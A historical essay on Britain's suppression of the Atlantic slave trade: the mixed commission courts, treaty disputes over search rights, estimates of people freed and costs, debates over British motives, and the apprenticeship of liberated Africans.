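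Nobody could appeal the court's verdict. If the judges condemned a ship, meaning they found it guilty, the court auctioned it, the two governments divided the proceeds, and the captors collected their bounty. The registrar wrote down each captive's name, age and distinguishing marks, and the court issued certificates of freedom. The captives officially became "liberated Africans", though what this meant depended on where they landed. The court had no power to punish the crew, most of whom went free and often found work on another slaver. If the judges released the ship, it could sail on with its captives, and the court could make the captor compensate the owner.

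The location of the court made a large difference to the outcome. The court at Freetown condemned 484 ships and released 29, while the court at Rio condemned 25 and released 14. Freetown presumably also got more of the clear cases, since the navy patrolled nearby and caught ships with captives still aboard.

### The equator

The Brazilian slavers *Activo* and *Perpetuo Defensor* had loaded their captives north of the equator, where the trade was illegal. The navy caught the ships south of the equator, where it had no right to seize them. In 1826 the Freetown court therefore returned both ships to their owners and awarded damages, subject to approval by the two governments.

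The captives, still aboard in quarantine, revolted, seized the boats and escaped to the shore. The court had to ask the government's lawyers in London whether Britain owed the owners for the captives who had died during the trial, for the delay to the ships, for the people who had escaped, or for nothing. The lawyers struggled to answer, but they let the colony treat the escapees as liberated Africans. The judgment would have sent the escapees to Brazil, so they were free because they had revolted.

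In 1833 a British warship caught the *Maria da Gloria* with 432 captives aboard and took it to Rio. The mixed commission there declined the case because the ship was Portuguese and the court could try only Brazilian ships. Joseph Denman, a young lieutenant, then took it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The Freetown judges agreed that it was a Portuguese slaver, but it had been captured south of the equator, where Portugal's treaty arguably still allowed the trade. They returned it to its owner, and it set out across the Atlantic a third time, bound for Bahia. In all, 208 of the captives died.

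The Portuguese seats on the Freetown court were empty, so British judges sent the ship back. "As men, our feelings have been greatly distressed," they wrote to Palmerston. He replied to the commissioners at Rio that they had got the law wrong. He argued that the ship was Brazilian, whatever flag it flew, because its owner lived and did business in Rio. If he was right, the Rio court could have freed everyone still alive when the ship reached it. Judges never again handed captives back with a returned ship. Denman, who had spent four months aboard, became one of the navy's most determined campaigners against the trade.

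### Empty ships and false flags

At first an officer could seize a ship only if he found captives on it. Some slave captains responded to an approaching cruiser by throwing their captives overboard. In 1822 and 1823 Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands agreed that a court could also condemn a ship if captives had been aboard earlier in the voyage. Judges could then rely on the ship's papers, witnesses and the lingering smell of the hold. But a slaver waiting off the coast to load captives was still safe from seizure, and cruisers could not watch every river mouth at night.

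In January 1823 the Dutch accepted a better rule, an equipment clause that let a court condemn a ship for carrying slaving gear even if no captive had ever come aboard. Later treaties listed ten items, including shackles, hatches with open gratings, spare planks for a second deck, an oversized boiler, and more water, rice or matting than the crew could need. Any one of these was enough to condemn the ship unless the owner could prove an innocent purpose. A captain with too many water casks, for instance, needed a customs certificate showing that they were for palm oil or other lawful cargo. The treaties thus placed the burden of proof on the owner, as the ruling in the *Amedie* case had done.

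The navy's bounties worked against the clause. From 1830 captors earned £5 for each living captive and, later, £4 a ton for an empty ship. An empty slaver of 150 tons would bring £600, and the same ship with 400 people in the hold would bring £2,000, before deductions. Brito notes that this gave naval captains a reason to wait until slavers had taken captives aboard.

The Dutch hardly traded in slaves by then, so their signature made little difference. Spain's signature in 1835 had more effect. Slavers soon used the Spanish flag less and the Portuguese flag much more, although the trade was growing anyway. They often carried two sets of papers and hoisted whichever flag denied the approaching warship the right to search them. The Portuguese consul in Havana supplied papers to slave ships until Britain complained and Lisbon dismissed him.

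The courts responded by determining a ship's nationality from where its owner lived and where it traded, rather than from its flag. In 1838 HMS *Electra* stopped the *Diligente*, which belonged to a Portuguese merchant living in Rio. The ship had a passport from the governor of Angola to carry "colonists" to Mozambique, on the other side of Africa, but it was heading for Brazil, and the "colonists" had been branded. The Rio court condemned it as Brazilian. The Freetown court used the same method to condemn Portuguese-flagged ships as Spanish, and even some American-flagged ones, with surprisingly little protest.

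### Portugal and the Act of 1839

Portugal still refused an equipment clause and a ban south of the equator. In 1839 Palmerston gave up negotiating and reinterpreted the treaty of 1817, which had left Portugal only the trade between its own possessions. He argued that since Brazil was now independent, Portugal had no possessions left in the Americas, and every Portuguese slaver crossing the Atlantic was breaking the treaty. He concluded that Britain could enforce the treaty by whatever means it liked.

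Palmerston knew that this argument was debatable. He wrote privately to his envoy in Lisbon that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", because several of its colonies would suit Britain very well. The House of Lords rejected his first bill after the Duke of Wellington and others objected that it was not Parliament's role to bring the country to the brink of war. To meet this objection, the government had the Crown order the seizures first, then asked Parliament only to protect the officers from lawsuits. Under the Palmerston Act, British warships could seize Portuguese slavers on either side of the equator and take them to British vice-admiralty courts, which had no Portuguese judge.

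Portugal called the Act "a flagrant violation of international law" but did not fight. In 1842 it signed a treaty with an equipment clause and a ban on the trade in all latitudes, and it then began to prosecute slavers in earnest. Palmerston got what he wanted by a method that Scott's judgment seemed to rule out. Unlike the captors of *Le Louis*, he had a treaty to cite, though he misread it, and Martinez thinks this made it harder for other countries to object.

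### France and the United States

France conceded a limited right of search in treaties of 1831 and 1833. British officers could search French ships in certain zones but had to hand over any they seized to French courts. Slavers largely stopped using the French flag after that. On 20 December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a joint treaty on similar lines, which included an equipment clause and declared the slave trade piracy. It was the closest the great powers came to the common right of search that Castlereagh had sought at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818.

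French deputies then attacked the treaty as a surrender to the British navy, and their government never ratified it. Austria, Prussia and Russia stayed in, but few slavers flew their flags. In 1845 France also ended the right of search that it had granted in the 1830s. Under a new treaty it promised to maintain its own squadron off the African coast, and British officers could board a ship flying the French flag only to check that it was really French. Later instructions limited this check to certain papers. Few slavers went back to the French flag, and France was by then policing its own ships, so its retreat seems to have harmed the campaign less than British ministers feared.

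The United States objected more strongly. British captains had taken sailors off American ships before the war of 1812, and Americans did not want British officers on board again for any reason. In 1841 Lord Aberdeen, Palmerston's successor as foreign secretary, tried to get round this by distinguishing search from "visit". He said Britain would not search American ships but could, without a treaty, stop a ship to check whether it was American. American lawyers replied that nobody had ever drawn this distinction. The Uruguayan jurist Carlos Calvo later surveyed the question and found that writers from several countries, including Britain, agreed with the Americans. An officer cannot check a flag without stopping the ship, which *Le Louis* had forbidden in peacetime. But if any ship could avoid being stopped by hoisting an American flag, the other treaties would be much less effective.

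In 1842 the United States agreed to keep a squadron off Africa but still refused any right of search. American law did not yet cover ships merely equipped for slaving. A slaver could therefore sail to Africa under the American flag, safe from the British, and change flags once it had loaded its captives.

### Brazil

According to Brito, Brazilian and British officials fought over the 1826 treaty clause by clause for almost twenty years, and each side used the law to get what it wanted. They argued over what an officer could search, what made a ship Brazilian, and when Britain owed damages. Histories of suppression usually present Brazil as either an obstacle to a good cause or the helpless victim of an empire, and Brito objects to both versions.

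Some of Brazil's legal objections were sound. Its legislature had never ratified an equipment clause, yet in 1839 the British judges at Rio and Freetown began condemning Brazilian ships that carried slaving equipment but no slaves. Freetown had no Brazilian judge to object. The Brazilian judge at Rio objected on his government's instructions, but the ship was still condemned when the lot fell to the British arbitrator. Martinez, who admires the courts, concedes that the Brazilians probably had the better legal argument. The Brazilian judges also wanted to let owners challenge verdicts through a procedure in Brazilian law, but the British judges refused, and the Brazilian government gave way in April 1839.

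Resistance outside the court was cruder. In the same month, during the trial of the *Ganges*, which had arrived with 419 captives, a crowd in Rio stoned the court's marshals and helped the ship's captain escape. The chief of police, Eusébio de Queirós, restored order.

Brazil's strongest legal argument was that the right of search and the mixed commissions had a time limit. They were to last fifteen years from 13 March 1830, when Brazil's ban on the trade took effect. On 12 March 1845 the Brazilian foreign minister wrote to the British envoy about their expiry. Brazil would not renew them and said it would suppress the trade under its own laws, which it had barely enforced since the 1830s.

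The Foreign Office was ready for this. Bethell cites a memorandum of November 1844 that compared Brazil's position with Portugal's in 1839. Brazil had agreed to treat slaving by its subjects as piracy in an article of the 1826 treaty that had no expiry date. Aberdeen argued that since any country could seize pirates, Britain could seize Brazilian slavers and try them in its own courts. Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act in August 1845. The Act had a firmer basis than the argument Scott had rejected in 1817, because Brazil had signed the clause. But two governments that agree to treat a crime as piracy may mean only that each will punish its own subjects for it. It would also be odd for Brazil to negotiate a fifteen-year limit on British searches and grant a permanent right to them in the same treaty.

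British courts then condemned Brazilian slavers in large numbers, but the trade to Brazil still grew, partly because Britain had removed the duties that kept Brazilian sugar out of its market. In 1850 and 1851 a few British warships began to attack slavers inside Brazilian waters and even in harbour, where no treaty or Act of Parliament could plausibly give them any rights. One of the warships exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. In September 1850 Brazil passed a new law against the trade, sponsored by Eusébio de Queirós, who was now minister of justice. This time the government enforced the law. Slavers landed more than 30,000 captives in Brazil in 1850, about 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853.

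Brazilian officials ended the slave trade to Brazil in three years by policing landings and sales, after four decades of naval patrols had failed to end it. They might not have acted when they did without British warships in their harbours, though Martinez adds that Brazilian opinion had been turning against the trade. Passing its own law also let the government stop the trade without seeming to surrender to Britain.

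This left Cuba, where slavers relied on the American flag. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln's government wanted British goodwill during the Civil War, so it finally accepted a treaty with both the right of search and mixed courts. It asked only that the idea appear to be American, so the two sides made up a correspondence in which the United States proposed the treaty. The new courts never heard a case, because slavers stopped using the American flag.

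### Were they human rights courts?

Martinez argues that the mixed commissions were the first international human rights courts. They were permanent courts whose judges came from different countries and applied treaties that openly condemned the trade as inhumane. They legally freed nearly 80,000 people. Most lawyers date international human rights law from the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, and Martinez thinks they have forgotten this earlier history.

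One objection is that Britain ran the system. Its navy brought in the ships, and its judges often sat alone. The Foreign Office told them when they had misread the law, and Palmerston once ordered them to write in black ink. When Portugal and Brazil would not cooperate, Britain switched to its own courts. Martinez accepts nearly all of this, including that the judges were not independent in the modern sense. She answers that the treaties gave Britain's actions a legitimacy that force alone could not, and points out that the modern tribunal for the former Yugoslavia depended on NATO soldiers to arrest its suspects. Her reply is fair, because a court that needs a powerful state behind it is still a court, although a weaker country in Brazil's position could reasonably question what purpose its own judge served.

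The captives' place in the proceedings is a more serious problem for her thesis. The mixed commissions took much of their procedure from prize law, in which a captor and an owner dispute a ship and its cargo. The judges asked about the ship's nationality, its position and what it carried, and the people on board were freed only if the answers favoured the captor. When the answers favoured the owner, as with the *Maria da Gloria*, it made no difference that the captives had been kidnapped and sold. The captives brought to Freetown could not start a case themselves, unlike James Somerset, whose case Martinez herself describes. Somerset, a slave from Virginia whose master had brought him to England, petitioned a London court for his release in 1772 and won.

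## How many people the naval campaign freed, what it cost and why Britain paid

Martinez counts nearly 80,000 people freed by the mixed commissions alone. Published totals for the whole naval campaign range from about 145,000 to about 214,000, mostly because writers include different navies, courts and years.

### Counting the people freed

The most familiar total is 150,000 people freed from 1,600 ships. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* gives it for the West Africa Squadron, the warships Britain stationed off the African coast, while Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) gives it for British patrols in general. Two larger totals also circulate, about 177,000 people from 1,985 ships and about 214,000 people for 1808 to 1896.

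*The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) gives the most useful breakdown by court. It credits the mixed commissions with close to half of everyone freed, although only those at Freetown, Havana, Rio and Luanda in Angola freed anyone. British admiralty courts, which had no foreign judges, freed slightly fewer. Courts in the United States, Brazil, France and Portugal's African colonies freed several thousand more. Haiti's navy stopped three slave ships. Other captives survived shipwrecks in the British Caribbean on the way to Cuba and never went before a court.

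If 80,000 is close to half the total, the total must be somewhat over 160,000, so 177,000 looks about right for all navies and courts together. The mixed commissions and the British admiralty courts together account for roughly 150,000, which is probably where the more familiar number comes from. The total of 214,000 covers three decades after the Atlantic trade had ended, so it presumably includes people the navy took off ships in the Indian Ocean. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* credits the British navy alone with nearly 200,000, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

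Robin Blackburn, a historian of slavery, writes in New Left Review that the West Africa Squadron seized 486 ships carrying 145,000 slaves between 1831 and 1865. The familiar total is 1,600 ships and about 150,000 people. The ship counts can be roughly reconciled, because Domingues da Silva and colleagues found that only one in three of the slavers that navies intercepted had captives on board, and a third of 1,600 is 533. The numbers of people are harder to reconcile. If both totals were right, the navy would have freed only about 5,000 people before 1831, or a dozen or so large shiploads, although the Freetown court had been sitting since 1819. Blackburn's figure may include captives who died between the capture and the verdict.

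The share of the trade this represents depends on how many captives left Africa. The Conversation gives 3.2 million for 1808 to 1863, which agrees well with the SlaveVoyages figures for the Atlantic trade as a whole. Blackburn's figure of some two million is too low, since SlaveVoyages figures show that nearly 1.8 million left between 1826 and 1850 alone.

| Probable coverage | People freed | Ships | Share of 3.2 million embarked |
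|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed commissions only | nearly 80,000 | – | 2.5% |
| British navy in the Atlantic | about 150,000 | 1,600 | 4.7% |
| All navies and courts in the Atlantic | about 177,000 | 1,985 | 5.5% |
| Atlantic and Indian Ocean, to 1896 | about 214,000 | – | not comparable |

Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that about six per cent of captives were rescued. They add that the share would roughly double without the trade to Cuba and Brazil that was still legal, which means that nearly nine in ten of the people shipped illegally were never rescued.

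### Interception, deterrence and closed markets

Patrols could also have reduced the trade by discouraging merchants from sending ships. Navies detained a little under a quarter of the slaving voyages after 1808. A merchant who expected to lose perhaps one ship in five would want a higher price for the captives he delivered, and some planters would then buy fewer. Seizing an empty slaver stopped that ship from carrying anyone, although the dealer on shore could sell his captives to the next one.

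Nobody can count the people whom the patrols deterred merchants from shipping. The trade out of West Africa reached more than 78,000 captives a year in the late 1840s, even though the patrols were then at their strongest. But demand was rising at the same time, because the Sugar Act of 1846 had begun to open the British market to Brazilian and Cuban sugar, and the trade might have been larger still without the patrols.

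*The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to trace how the patrols grew, how far they cut the trade, and whether enforcement at sea or changes in demand did more to end it. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, Britain had over 14 per cent of its fleet on anti-slavery patrol. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of the paper, the patrols were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade, and the big change came with Brazil's law of 1850. By mid-century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under the Brazilian or Portuguese flag, so closing the Brazilian market removed most of the trade.

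The navy still contributed to Brazil's law. Gwee and Tan think the Aberdeen Act, which let British warships seize Brazilian slavers, helped bring it about. Historians have long disputed how much it helped. Leslie Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended the trade to Brazil. Others have since pointed to slaveholders' fears of revolt and of yellow fever. Needell (2002), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, re-examined the evidence on all three explanations and doubts the newer ones.

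The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the slave trade. Their figure is far higher than the six per cent interception rate because it includes the closure of the Brazilian and Cuban markets, which they attribute to British coercion. If Bethell and Needell are right about Brazil, the 80 per cent estimate is defensible, but warships then did most of their good by threatening a government and much less by chasing slavers at sea.

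Pressure on governments could also go badly wrong. In 1840 Britain appointed the abolitionist David Turnbull as its consul-general in Havana, to press for a register of Cuba's slaves that would have let the mixed commission identify and free people whom traders had already landed illegally. After a slave revolt in 1844, the Cuban authorities cracked down harshly on free black people, and a law of 1845 forbade anyone to search plantations for illegally imported slaves. Cuba did not ban further imports until 1867.

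### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape call British suppression the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income every year, on average, from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their national product in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. They break the cost down as follows:

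| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Suppression itself: diplomacy, courts and navy | 0.05% |
| Payments to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09% |
| Customs duties the Treasury no longer collected | 0.08% |
| Slaving business given up, with the goods sold to slavers | 0.55% |
| Smaller sales of British goods in West Africa | 0.17% |
| Smaller sales of British goods in the West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
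| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar in British shops | 0.24% |
| Printed total | 1.78% |

The rows actually add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference of 0.17 percentage points equals the row for exports to West Africa, and Kaufmann and Pape do not explain it. They may have left that row out of the total to avoid double counting, since British manufactures for West Africa were largely what slave traders used to pay for captives. The omission could equally be a slip. Correcting the total would make little difference to their argument.

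Ships, courts and diplomacy together account for about a thirty-fifth of the printed total. The two largest rows, which cover the profits Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade and the exports it lost as its sugar colonies declined, make up more than half. Britain would have borne these losses even if it had never sent a warship against a foreign slaver, because they followed from its own ban on the trade in 1807 and from emancipation in 1833.

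They also depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Kaufmann and Pape start from a Britain whose ships carried 52 per cent of all captives between 1791 and 1805 and whose colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. By 1850 the colonies' share of world sugar had fallen to 15 per cent. A Britain with slaves would probably have done much better, but nobody can say how much of the trade it would have kept for sixty years. Giving up the profits of selling people was a sacrifice in economic terms, although the word is slightly odd here.

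Campaigners have since attributed the whole total to the West Africa Squadron. The historian Alan Lester describes a recent campaign for a memorial to the squadron in Portsmouth, whose supporters claimed that the squadron used half the naval budget and two per cent of GDP. Lester points out that only the first row of the table covers the squadron. He is right, but Kaufmann and Pape encouraged the mistake by heading their table as the costs of suppressing the slave trade and writing in their introduction that "efforts to suppress" it cost nearly two per cent of national income.

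The claim that the campaign took half the naval budget, which The Conversation also repeats, is no better. According to Eltis, whom Lester quotes, about 15 per cent of British warships in commission and nearly 10 per cent of naval manpower were on this duty at the peak in the mid-1840s. It is hard to see how a force of that size could have used half the budget. After the treaty of 1845, France kept 28 ships on its own patrol, which took a fifth of its naval resources. For a while, France was making a larger effort than Britain in proportion to its navy.

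Sullivan puts the cost of the campaign at almost £40 million, well above what Kaufmann and Pape's first row implies. The £20 million that Parliament paid the slave owners in 1833 was about five per cent of GDP, so 0.05 per cent would have been some £200,000 a year at the time, or £12 million over sixty years. Economic growth would raise that figure, though probably not to £40 million. The estimates may be based on different definitions of "suppression".

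Eltis found that, in absolute terms, Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had made in profits from it in the 46 years before 1807. Writers who want to show that Britain made amends for the trade like this comparison. But Eltis added that the profits had been a larger share of national income than the spending was, and British merchants had been in the trade for much longer than 46 years.

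Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died, mainly of disease. Their estimate includes sailors, soldiers in West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials of the Freetown court, so it is compatible with Sullivan's count of around 2,000 dead seamen and the 1,587 counted by the founder of the memorial campaign. The *Daily Mail* reached 17,000 by adding deaths from disease, which Kaufmann and Pape had already included.

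The campaign also contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and to several years of poor relations with France. Kaufmann and Pape connect it with the Crimean War as well. They argue that the quarrel with France over searches pushed Britain towards Russia, which made the tsar too confident that Britain would not fight him. So many other steps led from that quarrel to the war that it seems unwise to count the war among the campaign's consequences.

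### Did Britain gain from it?

The campaign before 1815 is easy to explain, because Britain was at war with most of the slave-trading countries and would have attacked their shipping anyway. After 1815, the patrols cost little for a country as wealthy as Britain, but they continued for half a century with little visible success and annoyed nearly every other maritime power. French and American critics said Britain was really after trade or control of the sea.

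The commercial explanation best fits the West Indian planters, who wanted their rivals in Cuba and Brazil cut off from new slaves too. But by the late 1830s, when Britain began to put serious pressure on those countries, the planters had almost no political influence left. Most other people in Britain stood to lose, since fewer slaves in Cuba and Brazil meant more expensive sugar and coffee. Some abolitionists predicted that legitimate trade with Africa would make up for the losses, but Kaufmann and Pape find that it did not.

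The Sugar Act of 1846 is also hard to reconcile with the commercial explanation. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* describes how opponents warned that cheap foreign sugar would ruin the British colonies and entrench slavery abroad while Britain was fighting the slave trade. Supporters answered that the Act would help the working class and the Treasury, and that the boost to slavery was temporary, unavoidable or imaginary. If the patrols had been meant to protect colonial sugar from slave-grown competition, it made little sense to keep paying for them after Parliament passed the Act and let that competition in.

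The right of search gave British officers authority over other countries' ships, but it is less clear what the navy gained from using it. The bases Britain acquired in West Africa lay thousands of miles from its main sea routes, and senior admirals complained in 1849 and 1850 that the squadron took ships from more important work. The bases became more useful during the conquest of Africa later in the century. Kaufmann and Pape say that nobody could have foreseen this even in 1860. That may be too strong, but the bases' later usefulness can hardly explain the decisions of the 1820s and 1830s.

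### Sin, votes and the squadron

Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's motive to religion. The core of the anti-slavery movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many of them believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen argued that England, which was suffering war and the threat of revolution, must "look to Africa and to the West Indies for the sources of his wrath". Dissenters also resented having to pay tithes to the Church and being barred from the universities. In the West Indies, planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries and the colonial clergy did not intervene. Dissenters came to see slavery, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of the same corruption.

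On this account, people were willing to pay for abolition because they thought they were saving England, and concern for distant strangers would not have been enough. There is good evidence that at least some supporters knew abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended.

Religious feeling alone could not carry Parliament, where committed abolitionists were never a majority. Kaufmann and Pape explain the abolitionists' success as a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's projects. The abolitionists, or "Saints", had nothing to trade because they agreed on little besides slavery, so the parties gave them what they wanted in return for the credit. In 1807 the governing elite wanted to look responsive to public opinion without conceding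 parliamentary reform. After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties in elections from 1835 to 1857 was between 4 and 16 per cent of the vote, so no government could safely offend Dissenters.

The best single piece of evidence that Britain was willing to pay to fight the slave trade is the fall of Lord Melbourne's government in 1841. The government proposed to end the duties that favoured colonial sugar, which were costing British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year. Even at Sullivan's high estimate, the whole naval campaign cost no more than these duties cost consumers in about eight years. Yet the debate turned to the slave trade, 33 of the government's own members deserted it, and it fell. Parliament gave way in 1846, when the public was pressing for cheaper sugar. Britain's willingness to pay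 therefore had a limit, but it was well above the cost of the patrols.

In 1850 William Hutt, the member who had led an inquiry into whether the patrols worked, moved in Parliament to end them and lost. Gwee and Tan analysed the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the dominant factor. Marginal Revolution concludes from this and the compensation payments that the campaign was primarily moral. The votes are evidence against the idea that members were simply protecting their investments. They are less useful for distinguishing members who believed in the cause from those with many believers among their voters, and Kaufmann and Pape's theory would predict many of the second kind.

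Kaufmann and Pape's theory also has a difficulty, because a good part of the organised abolitionist movement was asking the government to drop the policy that Dissenting votes had supposedly forced on it. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, by then the abolitionists' main organisation, opposed the gunboats. It wanted peaceful trade with African nations and pointed out that the squadron was failing to stop the traffic. Ministers may have judged that ordinary voters cared more about opposing the slave trade than about the society's objections to force. Kaufmann and Pape also allow for inertia, since the Foreign Office had had a slave trade department since 1821, and for national prestige, which helped to defeat Hutt's motion.

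The claim that Britain "never wavered" is too strong. Britain remained committed to suppressing the trade, but it gave priority to wars. Eltis shows that the squadron shrank sharply in 1840, when the navy needed ships for the Opium War in China, and again during the Crimean War.

### Blackburn's criticism

Reviewing Richard Huzzey's *Freedom Burning* in New Left Review, Blackburn gives a more political account of the same events. He argues that Britain's rulers took over a policy first proposed by pacifists and made it part of a new way of waging war. Abolition in 1807 helped the government outflank the peace movement and rally a tired public against Napoleon. After the war, abolition let Britain present itself as the arbiter of civilised commerce while it still bought slave-grown cotton and sugar and sold manufactures to slave traders. In 1846, when Parliament was letting in cheap sugar,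 Lord Clarendon admitted that Britain owed its revenue and its "very position in the world as a nation" to slave labour. In Blackburn's view, politicians then offered "abolitionist gunboats as compensation" for letting in the sugar.

Much of this is right. The direct cost of suppression was low enough for a government to pay for the sake of its reputation alone, and Kaufmann and Pape themselves explain the vote of 1807 partly by the rulers' need for legitimacy. The point about cotton is particularly strong, because hardly any abolitionists proposed taxing slave-grown cotton as they did slave-grown sugar, and British industry could not have done without it.

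The timing fits the compensation argument less well. The patrol off West Africa grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about fifteen, and then to about thirty from 1844, two years before the Sugar Act. A wish to make up for cheap sugar could help explain why Parliament kept the squadron in 1850, but not why it had already tripled. A government also gains legitimacy from opposing the slave trade only if much of the public hates the trade. Blackburn's explanation of ministers' motives therefore needs something like Kaufmann and Pape's explanation of voters' motives.

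Kaufmann and Pape's whole article rests on the claim that Britain lost materially by giving the abolitionists what they wanted. Lester therefore misreads them when he takes them to conclude that British policy was mostly a humanitarianism of self-interest. The passage he quotes, about the political needs of the ruling elite, explains why rulers gave in to the abolitionists, not what the abolitionists wanted. Some rulers were also abolitionists. Palmerston wanted to advance Britain's economic and imperial interests, as McGregor shows, and he also called the suppression of the slave trade the proudest achievement of his life.

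Abolitionists could be sincere and still have little respect for Africans. Most Dissenters believed that Africans were children of God, as able to reason as anyone else, and that slavery kept them from salvation. But according to Kaufmann and Pape, they knew little about African cultures and had a low opinion of them. They hoped to turn the people they freed into pious Christians and "docile, productive workers".

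## What happened to the people taken off slave ships

Captives whom the courts declared free seldom chose where they lived or whom they worked for. The Act of 1807 let British officials enlist them or bind them to a term of compulsory labour as apprentices, in theory to learn a trade. Clerks in Sierra Leone called them "Captured Negroes" and, from the early 1820s, "Liberated Africans". The Cuban and Brazilian term was *emancipados*.

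The idea was familiar in England, where parishes had bound out orphans and poor children for centuries, partly to spare local taxpayers. The historian Maeve Ryan found that leading abolitionists themselves proposed it for the captives (cited in *Abolition's Adolescence*, Anderson 2022). Zachary Macaulay, a former governor of Sierra Leone, was among those who believed that a set period of unfree labour would benefit both the colony and the people freed. In March 1808 the government gave the armed forces first choice of the able-bodied men and told the customs collector to find "prudent and humane" masters for the others, but it made no provision for anyone who refused.

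At least a few captives saw the new status as a loss. In 1812, according to Domingues da Silva and colleagues, six Africans aboard a condemned slaver asked the court to leave them off the register because they were free men who had never been slaves, and the court agreed.

### From the ship to the register

A captured ship could take almost as long to sail from Bonny to Freetown as a slave ship took to reach the eastern Caribbean, and captives died at much the same rate on both voyages. The sailors who took over the ship could also be brutal. On the *Progreso*, they forced the captives, mostly children, back into the hold and flogged them for stealing water, according to a Publishers Weekly review of *The Bonds of Freedom*, a 2025 book by the historian Jake Subryan Richards.

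Many people died after landing. Domingues da Silva and colleagues note that on St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic, a third of the Africans who landed during one period had died by its end. A naval surgeon wrote a damning report on the island's facilities.

In Freetown the captives waited in a walled compound called the Liberated African yard. A visitor in 1834 wrote that the officials registering them decided "in a glance" whether each was over or under fourteen. This mattered because officials treated children as candidates for apprenticeship and sent most adults to the army or to a village. They recorded what they had done with each person in the last column of the register, headed "Disposal". Officials registered 39 per cent of arrivals as fourteen or under. Anderson suggests that the true share was probably higher, because captors earned a larger bounty for an adult.

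### Where they went

Domingues da Silva and colleagues count 180,969 people who landed alive from intercepted or wrecked slave ships between 1800 and 1863. Their main destinations were as follows:

| Destination | People | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, after departures | about 60,000 | Village settlement, or apprenticeship, mainly for children |
| British Caribbean, with later transfers | about 55,000 | One to fourteen years' labour |
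| Brazil, after departures | about 11,000 | Fourteen years' labour, often longer |
| Cuba, on first landing | 10,799 | Hired-out labour; about 4,000 later moved to British colonies |
| Liberia | 5,000–6,000 | Seven to fourteen years' apprenticeship, mainly for children |
| Argentina | nearly 1,500 | Ten years' apprenticeship |

The table omits St Helena because officials shipped perhaps 95 per cent of the survivors there across the Atlantic. Smaller groups went to the Cape of Good Hope, Mauritius and elsewhere. The table also omits about 15,000 people the Cuban government itself seized after 1835, mostly just after they had landed. Domingues da Silva and colleagues exclude them from the total because their later lives differed so little from slavery.

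Anderson's *Abolition in Sierra Leone* gives a higher number: up to 72,284 of the 99,752 people who landed in the colony resettled there. The gap between the two numbers is close to the 11,000 or so people who may have walked home, so Anderson probably counts them as settlers.

### The *Eliza* and the *Baltimore*

In March 1808, HMS *Derwent* brought two captured American slave ships into Freetown with 167 people aboard, the first to arrive this way. Abolitionists had founded the colony as a home for former slaves, and the Crown had just taken it over. The government's instructions had not yet arrived. Governor Thomas Ludlam put the forty ablest men to work for the government for three years. He bound out the other eighteen men, fourteen women and ninety-five children as apprentices.

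Settlers bought the captives as apprentices from a cattle pen behind the fort. The gaoler, Jack Reed, allegedly announced that nobody could take "any of the slaves" without paying twenty dollars. Reed was one of the colony's Nova Scotians, black settlers whom Britain had promised freedom for taking its side in the American Revolutionary War. Those too old or infirm to attract a bid were given away. Twenty-one of the apprentices escaped, but the authorities caught them, put them in irons and locked them in the town gaol.

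Thomas Perronet Thompson, a 25-year-old friend of Wilberforce, arrived as governor in July, was appalled, and declared the apprenticeships void in August. "Their slaves are apprentices. Their purchases redemptions," he wrote of the colony's abolitionist backers, who arranged for his recall. But Thompson took two apprentices himself, girls of four and seven called Sybell and Coota, and officials issued several hundred more indentures while he was governor.

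The registers record a little of what happened to individuals. A nine-year-old listed as Jack went to Priscilla Gordon for eight years. A boy of eight left his mistress after nine months and went to another master. Two sisters listed near the start of the first register, Mary and Maria, did better. By the end of 1808 Mary had married a man from her own country. The sisters lived in a house their countrymen had built for them and supported themselves by taking in washing.

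### Apprentices and their complaints

After the scandal of 1808, settlers had to apply to the governor for apprentices. Adults in the early registers served three years on average. Younger children served longer than older ones, with five-year-olds averaging thirteen years. Supervision was poor. When officials called in the colony's 761 apprentices in May 1811, masters produced only 512. Seventy-two had run away, and officials could not account for another 115.

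Historians disagree about how important apprenticeship was in Sierra Leone. Domingues da Silva and colleagues describe a system that had largely collapsed by 1820, when under 8 per cent of the liberated Africans in the colony were apprentices, almost all of them children. That was a low point, as the governor, Charles MacCarthy, had handed most of the children to missionaries. After he died in 1824, his successors cut spending and gave the children to settlers instead. Anderson cites a register showing 4,700 apprentices at the end of 1832, about one in seven of the colony's people. Many masters in the villages had themselves been taken off slave ships. The Freetown registers list many children only as sent to a village, where the local manager could then apprentice them.

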